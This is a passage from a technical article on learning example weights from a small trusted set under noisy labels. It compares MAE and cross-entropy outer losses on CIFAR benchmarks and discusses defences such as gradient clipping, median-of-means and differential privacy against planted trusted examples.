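The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one per class. For each trusted example, gradient descent raises the logit of the given label, and the gradient with respect to that logit has magnitude $1-p_y$ under cross-entropy and $2p_y(1-p_y)$ under MAE.

| Probability of the given label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
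| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Once the model is fairly good, it assigns most wrong trusted labels a very low probability. These labels produce the largest gradients under cross-entropy but nearly zero gradients under MAE. For every model parameter, the MAE gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $2p_y$. An MAE outer loss therefore reweights the trusted set by the probability the model already assigns to each label.

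(The 2018 paper on generalized cross-entropy describes MAE as treating every example equally. That is true of the derivative with respect to the probability, which is always −2, but not of the derivative with respect to the logits or the parameters.)

The drawback of MAE is that it weakens the influence of hard examples with correct labels as well as examples with wrong labels. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog breed that gets a probability of 0.01 also has a pull of 0.02. Teams often put rare cases into a trusted set on purpose because the large set covers them badly, but under MAE those cases would have little effect until the model had learned to recognize them some other way.

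MAE also starts slowly when there are many classes. Early in training on CIFAR-100, every class has a probability near 0.01, so the gradient from each trusted example is about fifty times smaller than under cross-entropy. Unless the optimizer compensates, the weighting function hardly changes at first.

### What cross-entropy rewards when trusted labels are wrong

With uniform noise in the trusted labels, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of $1-\eta+\eta/K$. With ten classes and 60% noise, the probabilities are 0.46 for the true class and 0.06 for each of the others.

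Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, a clean label would raise that class's logit with a gradient of size 0.1. The noisy labels, on average, lower it with a gradient of size 0.44, because a less confident model now has a lower outer loss. Mislabelled training examples also make the model less confident, so they can gain weight. Under MAE, the same noisy labels still raise the logit on average, with a gradient of size 0.07.

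This problem grows during training. While the predictions are still nearly uniform across classes, the noise multiplies the expected cross-entropy gradient by about $1-\eta$ but hardly changes its direction, as with a symmetric loss.

In practice, cross-entropy did fairly well with noisy trusted labels. Ghosh and Lan suspect that the extra term caused by the noise is small because the weighting function is shallow and has weight decay. But for the confident prediction above, the extra term is 0.48 and the useful term is only 0.04. A more likely reason is that a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly would still pick the right class. It would be underconfident, but it would give the right class a probability of 0.46 and each other class only 0.06.

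### Flip noise breaks the guarantee

Under flip noise, the wrong labels all go to the same one or two classes, so their gradients don't cancel. Suppose 40% of the trusted trucks are labeled "car", and the model gives a truck a probability of 0.1 for truck, 0.6 for car and 0.3 for the other classes combined. With clean labels, the MAE gradient pushes the truck logit up with magnitude 0.18 and the car logit down with magnitude 0.12. With the noisy labels, the average gradient pushes the truck logit up with magnitude only 0.06 and the car logit up with magnitude 0.12, which reinforces the model's mistake.

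The expected MAE, $2(1-0.6\,p_{\text{truck}}-0.4\,p_{\text{car}})$, is still lowest when the model is certain of truck, the correct class. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry prove more generally that class-dependent noise doesn't change the best model under MAE if, within each class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one, and some model has zero loss on clean labels. But training follows the gradient, which can push the model further toward a wrong class it already favors.

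Ghosh and Lan point out that the direction is correct on average over all the ways of choosing the wrong class. This helps little with a single dataset, where mislabeled trucks are always labeled as cars.

### The experiments

Ghosh and Lan tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 1,000 trusted images, whose labels were either clean or as noisy as those of the large set. The table shows mean test accuracy over five random seeds. Flip noise here means that each mislabeled image gets the label of one of two other classes.

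| Noise | Clean trusted set, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted set, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted set, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 90.35% | 88.80% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 86.52% | 84.26% | 86.31% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 70.39% | 62.95% | 70.76% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 63.29% | 55.75% | 63.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% flip | 90.28% | 90.67% | 89.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 87.04% | 87.92% | 85.38% |
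| CIFAR-100, 20% flip | 64.01% | 63.69% | 65.46% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 57.38% | 56.46% | 57.41% |

Under uniform noise, MAE performs as well with wrong labels in the trusted set as with a clean trusted set. The benefit is largest on CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy loses more than seven points at both noise rates. MAE's CIFAR-100 result at 60% noise is impressive because only about four trusted images per class are correctly labelled.

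Under flip noise, where the theorem doesn't apply, the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, MAE was the worst of the three at both noise rates, and at 40% it was 2.5 points behind cross-entropy with the same noisy labels. On CIFAR-100, it matched or slightly beat the clean trusted set. With 30% of labels flipped to a single class, MAE reached 88.7% on CIFAR-10, against 91.0% for the clean set, and the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100. A team that expects systematic confusions between a few classes therefore has no clear reason to choose MAE.

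Ghosh and Lan also tried 70% uniform noise, where MAE beat cross-entropy by about 15 points on CIFAR-10 but only about 1.5 on CIFAR-100. This reverses the pattern at 60%, and they don't explain why.

Ghosh and Lan didn't report results for MAE with a clean trusted set and a noisy large set, so it isn't clear how much of MAE's performance comes from tolerating wrong labels and how much from being a better outer loss in general. With no noise in either set, MAE was ahead in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, so a small part of its performance may be unrelated to wrong labels. Their published code has separate options for the outer loss and for clean or noisy trusted labels, so the missing experiment would be easy to run.

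Even with a noisy trusted set and cross-entropy as the outer loss, reweighting did far better than ordinary training, which reached 30.9% on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise. But Ghosh and Lan took the 30.9% from the Meta-Weight-Net paper and trained their own models with a smaller learning rate than that paper used, so differences like this may explain some of the 25-point gap.

### Accurate models with badly ranked weights

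Ghosh and Lan use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the weights rank correct examples above wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example has a higher weight than a randomly chosen wrong one. Each entry below is the best AUC reached during training, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Noise | Clean trusted set, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted set, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted set, MAE |
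|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 0.96 (86.5%) | 0.89 (84.3%) | 0.99 (86.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, 20% two-class flip | 0.95 (90.3%) | 0.25 (90.7%) | 0.97 (89.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, 40% two-class flip | 0.96 (87.0%) | 0.51 (87.9%) | 0.97 (85.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, 40% two-class flip | 0.60 (57.4%) | 0.56 (56.5%) | 0.90 (57.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, 30% one-class flip | 0.51 (66.8%) | 0.47 (66.4%) | 0.75 (66.7%) |

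Oddly, the model in the second row was the most accurate of the three, even though its AUC was 0.25. That is much worse than guessing, since the mislabelled example had the higher weight in three out of four pairs.

Mislabelled examples usually have higher losses than correct ones, so with an AUC of 0.25, the weighting function must have mostly given more weight to examples with higher losses, which is the opposite of what it should do. The preference for underconfident models described above could cause this, because training on high-loss examples is an effective way to reduce confidence.

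A low AUC doesn't have to hurt accuracy, because AUC depends only on the order of the weights. If every correct example had a weight of 0.50 and every wrong one 0.51, AUC would be 0, but the difference in weights would barely affect the model. Ghosh and Lan found that the weights from MAE lay in a narrower range than those from the clean trusted set, and suggest this as a reason why MAE's better AUC didn't improve accuracy. They compared the ranges only for these two versions.

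If the weights in the odd case were also nearly equal, training was close to ordinary training with a smaller learning rate. Ordinary training reached only 76.8% at this noise level, but that number also comes from the Meta-Weight-Net paper. A run with equal weights and otherwise identical settings would show whether the weighting function contributed anything. This comparison is worth running because Ren and colleagues' control with random weights came within a point of their full method on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

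So high accuracy alone doesn't show that the weights are right. To check them more directly, a team can have an expert relabel a few hundred random examples from the large set and see whether the mislabelled ones have lower weights. This check matters most if the team also wants to use the weights to find and correct errors, a task where MAE has a clear advantage in these results.

### Smaller trusted sets and uneven noise

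Ghosh and Lan used 1,000 trusted images throughout, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with a small noisy trusted set. By the $(1-\eta)^2$ rule, 1,000 labels with 60% noise are equivalent to about 160 clean ones. Ren and colleagues saw no benefit from more than 100 clean images on CIFAR-10 with 40% flip noise, so 1,000 noisy ones may have been more than enough. At the same 60% noise, a trusted set of 100 would be equivalent to only 16 clean labels, and on CIFAR-100 it would have one image per class, with about 59 mislabelled.

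If the trusted labels can be as bad as those in the large set, a team can enlarge the trusted set by moving examples over from the large one. Moving 6,250 of 50,000 examples would give about the same signal as 1,000 clean labels, but would remove an eighth of the training data. Ghosh and Lan didn't try this.

Real noise rates also vary from one example to the next. If the wrong labels still spread evenly over the classes, the noise multiplies the gradient of trusted image $j$ by $1-\eta_j$. Clear photographs with 20% noise would count four times as much as blurry ones with 80%, and the direction of the meta-gradient would shift towards whatever helps on clear photographs.

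For this kind of noise, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry prove that the best model stays the same if it has zero loss on clean labels. If its lowest possible loss is $r$ instead, training on noisy labels can lead to a clean loss of up to

$$\frac{r}{1-\eta_{\max}K/(K-1)}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest noise rate of any example and the draw excludes the true class. With ten classes, $\eta_{\max}=0.6$ and $r=0.1$, the limit is 0.3. In practice, a blurry photograph of a truck is also more likely to get the label "car" than "frog", which adds the problems of flip noise. The theorem allows such errors in the large set, but not in the trusted set, and Ghosh and Lan tested neither case.

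### Other robust losses

The theorem holds for any symmetric loss, and several now exist. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) explains that dividing a positive loss by its total over all possible labels makes it symmetric. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.991 and 0.001, this division would reduce a wrong label's cross-entropy from 6.9 to $6.9/62.2=0.11$.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives another general way to turn an ordinary loss into a symmetric one. It also studies the unhinged loss, which is essentially the average of all the logits minus the logit of the given label. The gradient on that logit has magnitude $1-1/K$, or 0.9 with ten classes, whatever the model predicts. A symmetric loss therefore doesn't have to give hard examples almost no gradient, as MAE does. But the unhinged loss has no lower bound,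 so a model can keep reducing it by making its logits larger, and training needs another constraint such as weight decay.

Generalized cross-entropy, $(1-p_y^q)/q$, is a compromise between cross-entropy and MAE. It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and equals half of MAE at $q=1$. With $q=0.7$, a label with probability 0.01 has a pull of 0.04. For $q$ between 0 and 1, the loss isn't symmetric, so uniform errors no longer cancel exactly. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) report that existing versions tend to underfit complex datasets, and they propose one that is easier to optimize.

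These papers are about losses for training the classifier itself. Underfitting may matter less for an outer loss that trains only a small weighting function, but that needs to be tested separately. Recent theory doesn't settle the question either, since Zhang, Holtz and colleagues assume that the trusted labels are clean.

### Relying less on the trusted labels

Later methods rely less on trusted labels or don't use them at all. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Self-Taught On-the-Fly Meta Loss Rescaling* (2024) draws its outer batches from the noisy training data and multiplies their losses by the weights it is learning. Examples that look like outliers then have less influence on both objectives. As with MAE, a hard but correctly labeled example can lose its influence. Here the mistake can reinforce itself, because an example with a low weight has little effect on later changes to the weighting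 function.

*DAC-MR* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) drops the labels from the outer objective. It alters each image in ways that shouldn't change its class, and chooses the weighting function so that the trained model makes similar predictions for both versions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Meta-Weight-Net did about as well with this objective as with a clean trusted set in almost all noise settings. Wrong labels can't affect this objective directly, but a model can make consistent but wrong predictions, so the method still depends on the large set for the correct classes.

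Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) tested the same idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B, in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of these labels. For the outer objective, they translated each prompt into Chinese and back, and rewarded the model for preferring the same response as it did for the original prompt.

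GPT-5.1 then compared the model's answers to 800 test prompts with those of a model trained without weights. On a summarization task with 20% flipped labels, the method won 61.6% of comparisons, against 52.8% for the same weighting function with a clean trusted set. With 40% flipped labels, the clean set did slightly better, winning 62.6% against the method's 61.1%. Qu and colleagues suggest that correct labels alone weren't enough because their clean set may not have represented the full range of preferences.

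Their results again show good performance from weights that barely separate correct labels from wrong ones. On a dialogue task with 40% flipped labels, the mean weight was 0.52 for correct pairs and 0.50 for flipped ones, yet the model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24 percentage points. A fixed formula with no outer objective achieved a margin of 20 points, and with 800 prompts the 4-point difference could easily be chance.

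Qu and colleagues didn't test MAE, although it suits preference labels unusually well. With only two labels, random flips are uniform noise, so the theorem applies to them. A flip rate of 40% corresponds to $\eta=0.8$, because half of the labels redrawn at random would be correct. The signal would be 0.2 times as strong, and a noisy trusted set would need about 25 times as many pairs as a clean one.

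## Planted trusted examples: limiting the pull of each one

MAE tolerates wrong trusted labels when they are random, because random errors tend to cancel. Ghosh and Lan's theorem doesn't cover an attacker, who can choose errors that add up. MAE limits each example's gradient, but the gradient is largest when the model gives the label a probability near 0.5, so an attacker could plant plausible labels.

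A team worried about tampering therefore needs to limit the influence of every trusted example, whatever it contains. It can clip gradients, replace the mean with a median, or add random noise. All of these protect a large trusted set much better than a small one. No published work seems to test any of them against planted examples in a reweighting method's trusted set, so what follows mostly applies results from ordinary robust training.

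### Clipping each trusted gradient

A planted example with a gradient of length $G$ contributes up to $G/m$ to the mean trusted gradient, and a plain mean does not limit $G$. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, make the same point about distributed training, where one faulty machine can completely skew the average gradient.

Clipping shortens every gradient that is longer than some limit $C$. If $h_j$ is the gradient of trusted example $j$, the mean uses

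$$h_j\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert h_j\rVert}\right)$$

Replacing one example now moves the mean by at most $2C/m$, which happens when the old and new gradients both have length $C$ and point in opposite directions. Replacing $k$ examples moves the mean by at most $2kC/m$.

In an earlier example, nine honest gradients of (1, 0) and one planted gradient of (0, 10) had a mean of (0.9, 1), so a mislabelled training example with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) gained weight. With $C=1$, the mean is (0.9, 0.1). Its dot product with the mislabelled example's gradient is −0.46, so the example correctly loses weight.

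When $C=1$, five planted examples among 100 can move the mean by up to 0.1, enough to cancel a true mean gradient of length 0.1. This worst case occurs when the five examples they replace all had gradients of length 1 in the useful direction. If the replaced examples had average gradients, the mean would fall from 0.1 to 0.045. With 1,000 trusted examples, five planted ones can move the mean by at most 0.01.

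For a training example with gradient $g_i$, the dot product changes by at most $2kC\lVert g_i\rVert/m$. Planted examples can therefore reverse its sign only when it is small, and small dot products are also the most likely to change sign by chance.

Lowering the clipping threshold $C$ stops helping once it is below the length of nearly all gradients from the genuine trusted examples. Halving $C$ then halves the contributions of both planted and genuine examples to the mean gradient, and the normalization in Ren and colleagues' algorithm cancels the change. Clipping also reduces the influence of hard examples with correct labels, as MAE does.

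A fixed $C$ may become too large late in training. The gradients of honest examples shrink as the model fits them, while a planted example that the model can't fit still has a long gradient. A team could instead reset $C$ at each step to the median gradient length in the trusted set. As long as fewer than half of the examples are planted, that median stays within the range of gradient lengths for the honest examples.

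The limit $2kC/m$ applies to a single step, but planted examples can push in the same direction at every step. Bao and colleagues' weight decay on the logits would keep these shifts from adding up indefinitely.

### Median-of-means, step by step

A median is much harder to move than a mean, because an extreme value counts no more than any other value on the same side. Median-of-means combines the two:

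1. Shuffle the trusted set and split it into $K$ groups of equal size, with $K$ greater than $2k$.
2. Average the gradients within each group.
3. Take the median of the group averages. For vectors, Chen and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
4. Use the result in place of the mean trusted gradient.

Each planted example can affect the average of only one group. If there are $k$ planted examples and more than $2k$ groups, most groups contain no planted example, so the median stays within the range of the clean group averages. With five planted examples, this requires at least 11 groups, or about nine examples per group when $m=100$.

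The average of a small group of examples is noisy. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* uses the standard bound that the average of $B$ examples differs from the true mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $\sigma^2/(Bt^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one example.

This bound triples when the number of examples drops from nine to three. As *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) also points out, nothing can be predicted about a group that contains a planted example, so the clean groups have to outnumber the rest.

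The proof by Chen and colleagues allows slightly fewer than half of the machines to be faulty. With $q$ faulty machines, the error can be up to $\sqrt q$ times that of the best method when no machines are faulty. Because the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, making up for five faulty machines could take five times as much data, though the researchers note that a better analysis might reduce this factor. The proof also assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex.

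### How many groups?

Using the minimum number of groups gives weak protection. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) shows that with $k$ planted examples, the result lies between the clean group averages $k$ places below and $k$ places above the middle. With 11 groups and five planted examples, those are the lowest and highest of the 11 clean averages.

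Consider one weight whose dot products have a true mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier illustration. Suppose the five planted examples fall in different groups and pull those groups' averages far down. The third column of the table gives the average result for normally distributed data.

| Groups | Examples per group | Average result under attack | Gradient length needed for a guarantee |
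|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | −0.32 | 9.8 |
| 19 | 5 | −0.10 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 4 | −0.06 | 6.0 |
| 33 | 3 | −0.03 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.03 | 20.5 |

With 11 groups, the attack reverses the sign of the update. Median-of-means keeps the right sign only when each group is a single example. Clipping the same dot products to between −1 and 1 and averaging them gives about 0.015, so in this illustration clipping does better than median-of-means with any group size above one.

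Groups of one look best here because normal data is symmetric, so its median equals its mean. Real gradients are often lopsided. Late in training, most trusted examples have gradients near zero and a few hard ones have large gradients, so the hard ones would have almost no effect on a median of single examples. Averaging within larger groups preserves their influence, but a small trusted set then yields fewer groups, and the planted examples can more easily contaminate most of them.

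The last column comes from a theorem in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), which doesn't assume symmetry. If an attacker replaces $q$ of $n$ vectors, the geometric median still points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient, provided that gradient is longer than

$$\frac{2n-2q}{n-2q}\,\sqrt{n-q}$$

times the typical random deviation of one vector. The table applies this to group averages and gives the length in multiples of the typical deviation of one trusted example. The requirement is lowest at between 15 and 20 groups and almost doubles at 11, where the denominator $n-2q$ is only 1. In the illustration the true signal is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any number of groups.

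If nobody has tampered with the trusted set, median-of-means loses fairly little accuracy compared with the plain mean. For normal data it is about a quarter noisier, which is equivalent to losing roughly a third of the trusted set.

Groups can also overlap. *K-bMOM* (2020) draws many groups at random with replacement, and requires each to have a better than even chance of containing no planted example:

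$$\left(1-\frac km\right)^{B}>\frac12$$

With 5% planted examples, groups can have up to 13 members, and with 20%, only three. Sizes near the limit require many more groups, however. At 5%, by the paper's formula, a 95% chance that most groups are clean requires about 8,400 groups of 13, but only about 90 groups of nine.

Storing a separate gradient for each group takes a lot of memory when the model is large. With a weighting function like Meta-Weight-Net's, a team could compute a meta-gradient for each group and take their median, since each meta-gradient has only 301 numbers.

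### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Clipping and medians limit what planted examples can do in one step, while differential privacy limits their effect on the whole training run. A randomized method is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, when any one example is replaced, an outcome that had probability $p$ now has probability at most $e^{\epsilon}p + \delta$. Researchers developed differential privacy to stop models from revealing personal data, but the same bound limits how much an attacker can change the probability of any outcome by planting examples.

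The stability bound of Bao and colleagues, written $b$ here because $\epsilon$ now measures privacy, works in a similar way. Replacing trusted examples one at a time showed that $k$ planted examples can change the expected loss by at most $kb$.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the same argument to privacy. With $\delta=0$ and a nonnegative loss, replacing one example multiplies the expected loss by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so replacing $k$ multiplies it by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. For a method with an expected error rate of 5% and $\epsilon=0.1$, five planted examples can raise the error rate to at most 8.2%, and 20 can raise it to at most 37%. With $\epsilon=1$, the factor for five examples is 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

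Privacy is a stronger guarantee than stability when the error rate is low, because its bound multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it. A method with $\epsilon=0.1$ is also stable with $b\approx0.105$, but adding $b$ once for each of five planted examples would allow the error rate to rise by 53 percentage points, compared with 3.2 under the privacy bound.

*Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (Kornowski, 2024) gives a private algorithm for problems with an inner and an outer objective. At each outer step, it solves the inner problem with noisy gradient descent, computes the outer gradient at the noisy solution, and adds more noise before updating the outer parameters. The inner noise is necessary because even one exact outer gradient can reveal the training data. A team concerned only with protecting the trusted set could probably add noise to just the clipped trusted gradient,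 since the trusted examples affect training only through that gradient.

### What the noise costs

The amount of noise depends on how far one example can move the clipped mean, which is $2C/m$. For a single step, a standard rule quoted by Kornowski requires normal noise in each coordinate with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2C}{m}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

Each step uses part of the privacy allowance, so a longer run needs more noise at every step. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, with $C=1$ and a total of $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. With 100 trusted examples, the noise required by the standard rules still has a standard deviation of 7.4 after averaging over the whole run, which is 74 times a signal of 0.1. With 10,000 trusted examples, the standard deviation is 0.074. Tighter ways of adding up the privacy loss might reduce both figures about tenfold, but with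 100 examples the noise would still be several times the signal.

The theory of two-level problems gives a similar picture. Kornowski bounds the length of the outer gradient that remains at the end, which would be zero at an optimum. The bound grows with the number of outer parameters $d$ and with the number of model parameters. Lowy and Liu (2025), in *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization*, remove the dependence on the model parameters and reach a bound of the order of

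$$\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon N}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. Halving it takes four times as much data. Replacing 50,000 free weights with the 301 numbers of a weighting function would reduce it by a factor of 3.6, which is another reason to prefer a weighting function when the trusted set is small.

For convex outer objectives, Lowy and Liu also prove that no private algorithm can do much better than theirs, so most of the error that privacy adds is unavoidable. All these results assume a strongly convex inner loss, which neural networks don't have. For a trusted set of a few hundred examples, clipping without noise seems more practical.

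### An experiment with a contaminated trusted set

The closest direct evidence comes from *META-SIFT* (2022), in which Zeng, Pan and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with 100 trusted images and 20% of the training labels changed at random. Test accuracy was 91.2% with a clean trusted set, 81.8% when 20 of the trusted images were mislabelled, and 70.0% with ordinary training. The wrong trusted labels therefore removed a little under half of the benefit of reweighting.

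The nine-point loss is much larger than the roughly two points that Ghosh and Lan saw on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, even though more of their trusted labels were wrong. They used 1,000 trusted images, so the smaller set in the experiment that lost nine points may explain the difference, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Both used random wrong labels, so neither tested an attack. Mislabelled images chosen for their effect on the weights could do more damage.

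Zeng and colleagues state in their abstract that five defences deteriorate dramatically when planted examples make up less than 1% of the trusted set, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *SAGE*. The claim doesn't match the reweighting result, which involved 20% wrong labels. Of the other four defences, one failed at 0.8%, two were tested at 1% and one at 3%.

The most striking failure was in a detector for images with a hidden trigger, a small pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer. One planted image among 100 trusted ones cut its detection rate from 99.95% to 3.11%. The detector doesn't reweight examples, so this shows only that a single planted image can ruin some methods that rely on a small trusted set.

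### Keeping planted examples out

Expert checking defends well against wrong labels but poorly against subtly altered images. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional annotators to inspect sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them manipulated in one of 16 ways. The annotators missed about 8% of the images whose label alone was changed, but over 86% of those whose pixels alone were changed. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

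At these rates, inspection would reduce the share of planted images from 10% to about 1% if only the labels were wrong, but only to about 9.5% if the pixels were altered. A trusted set of 100 images would contain one planted image in the first case and nine or ten in the second. With ten planted images, median-of-means would need at least 21 groups, so each group could have no more than four images.

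Zeng and colleagues propose selecting the trusted set automatically. Their method learns example weights so that a model trained on the highly weighted images has a high loss on the rest, then keeps the images with the highest weights. It assumes that planted images are a minority and differ from clean ones. In 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10, none of the 1,000 selected images was planted, and Meta-Weight-Net did about as well with such a set as with a clean one. But the method probably favours typical images, so the trusted set may lack the hard cases that a team most wants in it.

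Han and colleagues instead use any planted examples that experts do find. They compare each training image with a few verified clean and verified planted images, and remove the training images that most resemble the planted ones. The image features come from a separate dataset, so the method fits no parameters to the verified images and can't overfit them in the usual way. On CIFAR-10, the method found at least 480 of 500 planted images in every attack without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. It still needs experts who can recognize some planted images, and the annotators in the earlier study rarely could when only the pixels had changed.

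## Splitting the trusted data: held-out parts, rotation and cross-validation

Every remedy so far has a setting to choose, such as a clipping threshold, a penalty strength or a number of groups. To choose it, a team has to measure how good each resulting model is, but it can't do this on the trusted examples used to reweight the training data. Thousands of training steps have lowered the loss on those examples, so the model does better on them than on new ones.

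The bias also favours weaker penalties, which let the weights fit the steering examples more closely and so usually look better on those examples even when they are worse on new data. The team therefore has to hold out some trusted labels for judging the model, which leaves fewer for steering.

### Dividing 100 trusted labels

Suppose a team has 100 trusted labels and uses 80 to learn the training-example weights and 20 to evaluate the resulting model. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/20}\approx0.09$. A 95% interval would run from about 62% to 98%, which is too wide to be of much use for choosing between settings.

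Five-fold rotation, also called cross-validation, repeats the training five times and leaves out a different 20 labels each time. All 100 labels then contribute to the score, and the standard error falls to about 4 points, but training takes five times as much computation. The 4-point estimate assumes that the folds are independent. The real error is probably somewhat larger, because the five models share the large set and any two of them share 60 of their 80 steering examples.

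Comparing two settings is a little easier than measuring the accuracy of either one, because both models are tested on the same images. Suppose model A alone is right on 10% of images and model B alone on 5%, so that A is 5 points more accurate. The standard error of the measured difference is 8.6 points with 20 images and 3.8 with 100. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 240 images. A set of 100 trusted labels is therefore large enough to identify a terrible setting but too small for fine-tuning a good one.

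Trying many settings brings the bias back. If 20 settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 4 points, the best score will be about 7 points too high on average. The excess is smaller in practice because all the settings are scored on the same images, but the best setting's score still isn't a fair estimate of its accuracy.

### Rotation step by step

1. Shuffle the trusted set and divide it into five folds with the same mix of classes. Keep near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same jacket, in the same fold.
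2. Leave out one fold and train a new model on the large set, with the other four folds steering the weights.
3. Score the model on the fold left out.
4. Do this for each fold and average the five scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each setting on a short list, and pick the best.
6. Train the final model with that setting and all 100 trusted labels.

Each run has to start from scratch, because a model or weighting function carried over from another run has already been trained using the labels held out to evaluate it.

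Instead of taking step 6, the team could combine the five sets of weights from the five runs. It would rescale each set to the same total, average the five weights of each training example, and train the final model with the averages. If the weights come from a weighting function, the team should average the output weights rather than the network's parameters, because networks with very different parameters can compute the same curve. Ren and colleagues' algorithm discards its weights at every step, so the team would first have to record them and average them over each run.

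Averaging across the five runs can smooth out random differences between them, but it doesn't remove the sampling error of the trusted set. In the one-step formula, the update depends on the mean trusted gradient. Each trusted example belongs to four of the five steering sets and makes up 1/80 of each, so its share of the average is $\frac45\times\frac1{80}=\frac1{100}$, the same as when all 100 examples steer a single run.

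The spread of the five weights is more useful. A standard method called the jackknife turns it into an estimated standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(w_i)\approx\sqrt{\frac45\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(w_i^{(k)}-\bar w_i\big)^2}$$

Here $w_i^{(k)}$ is the weight of example $i$ in run $k$, and $\bar w_i$ is its average over the five runs. If the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, their average is 0.7 and the standard error is 0.6. If they are 0.72, 0.70, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.68, the average is again 0.7 but the standard error is only 0.03. The first weight depends heavily on a few trusted examples, so it makes sense to pull it towards the default, as a prior would, and to leave the second alone. Random differences between runs also increase the standard error, so a large one doesn't always mean that the weight depends heavily on a few trusted examples.

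### Rotation with wrong or planted labels

Rotation doesn't correct wrong trusted labels, because the folds used to evaluate the model have the same kinds of errors as the folds used to guide its training. Suppose 40% of the trusted labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes. A model with a true accuracy of 80% then agrees with about 49% of the labels, and one with 90% agrees with about 54%. The better model still tends to score higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, so detecting it takes at least three times as many labels. Flip noise, where one class is often mislabeled as another specific class, is worse because a model can learn the same mistake. If trucks are often labeled as cars, a model that classifies trucks as cars matches those wrong labels, and rotation may select the setting that produced it.

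Each planted example can change the measured accuracy by at most one percentage point, so five of them can change it by at most five points. Planted examples are more dangerous when used for steering, because each one steers four of the five runs. Most of the runs are then contaminated, so taking the median of the five weights gives no protection. Median-of-means works because each planted example affects only one group. A team could get the same effect by steering each run with one fold and evaluating it on the other four, but 20 examples is very few to steer with.

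### New splits at every step

In *Deep Bilevel Learning*, Jenni and Favaro split the data again at every training step. They draw both parts from the large set, so the weights have no small fixed set to overfit.

A typical step draws eight batches with the same mix of labels. One serves as the validation part, and the other seven are the training part. Each training batch gets a single weight, which all of its images share. Let $g_v$ be the gradient of the validation batch and $g_i$ the gradient of training batch $i$. The weights $\omega_i$ minimize

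$$-\sum_i\omega_i\,g_v\cdot g_i+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\lVert\sum_i\omega_i\,g_i\Big\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i\omega_i^2$$

The first term is the predicted change in the validation loss. The second discourages long steps, for which the prediction would be unreliable, and the third is a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero, and ignoring the interactions between different training batches, gives

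$$\omega_i=\frac{g_v\cdot g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2/\lambda+\mu}$$

The last step is to divide each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

The numerator is the same kind of dot product that Ren and colleagues use, but the denominator reduces the influence of long gradients. With a small $\mu$, a gradient ten times as long as another gets a tenth of the weight, so both move the model the same distance. Under Ren and colleagues' rule, the longer one would move the model a hundred times as far.

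Jenni and Favaro also keep negative weights. With only two batches, their method follows the training gradient if it agrees with the validation gradient and reverses it if it doesn't. Normalization limits the size of the step, as in Ren and colleagues' algorithm.

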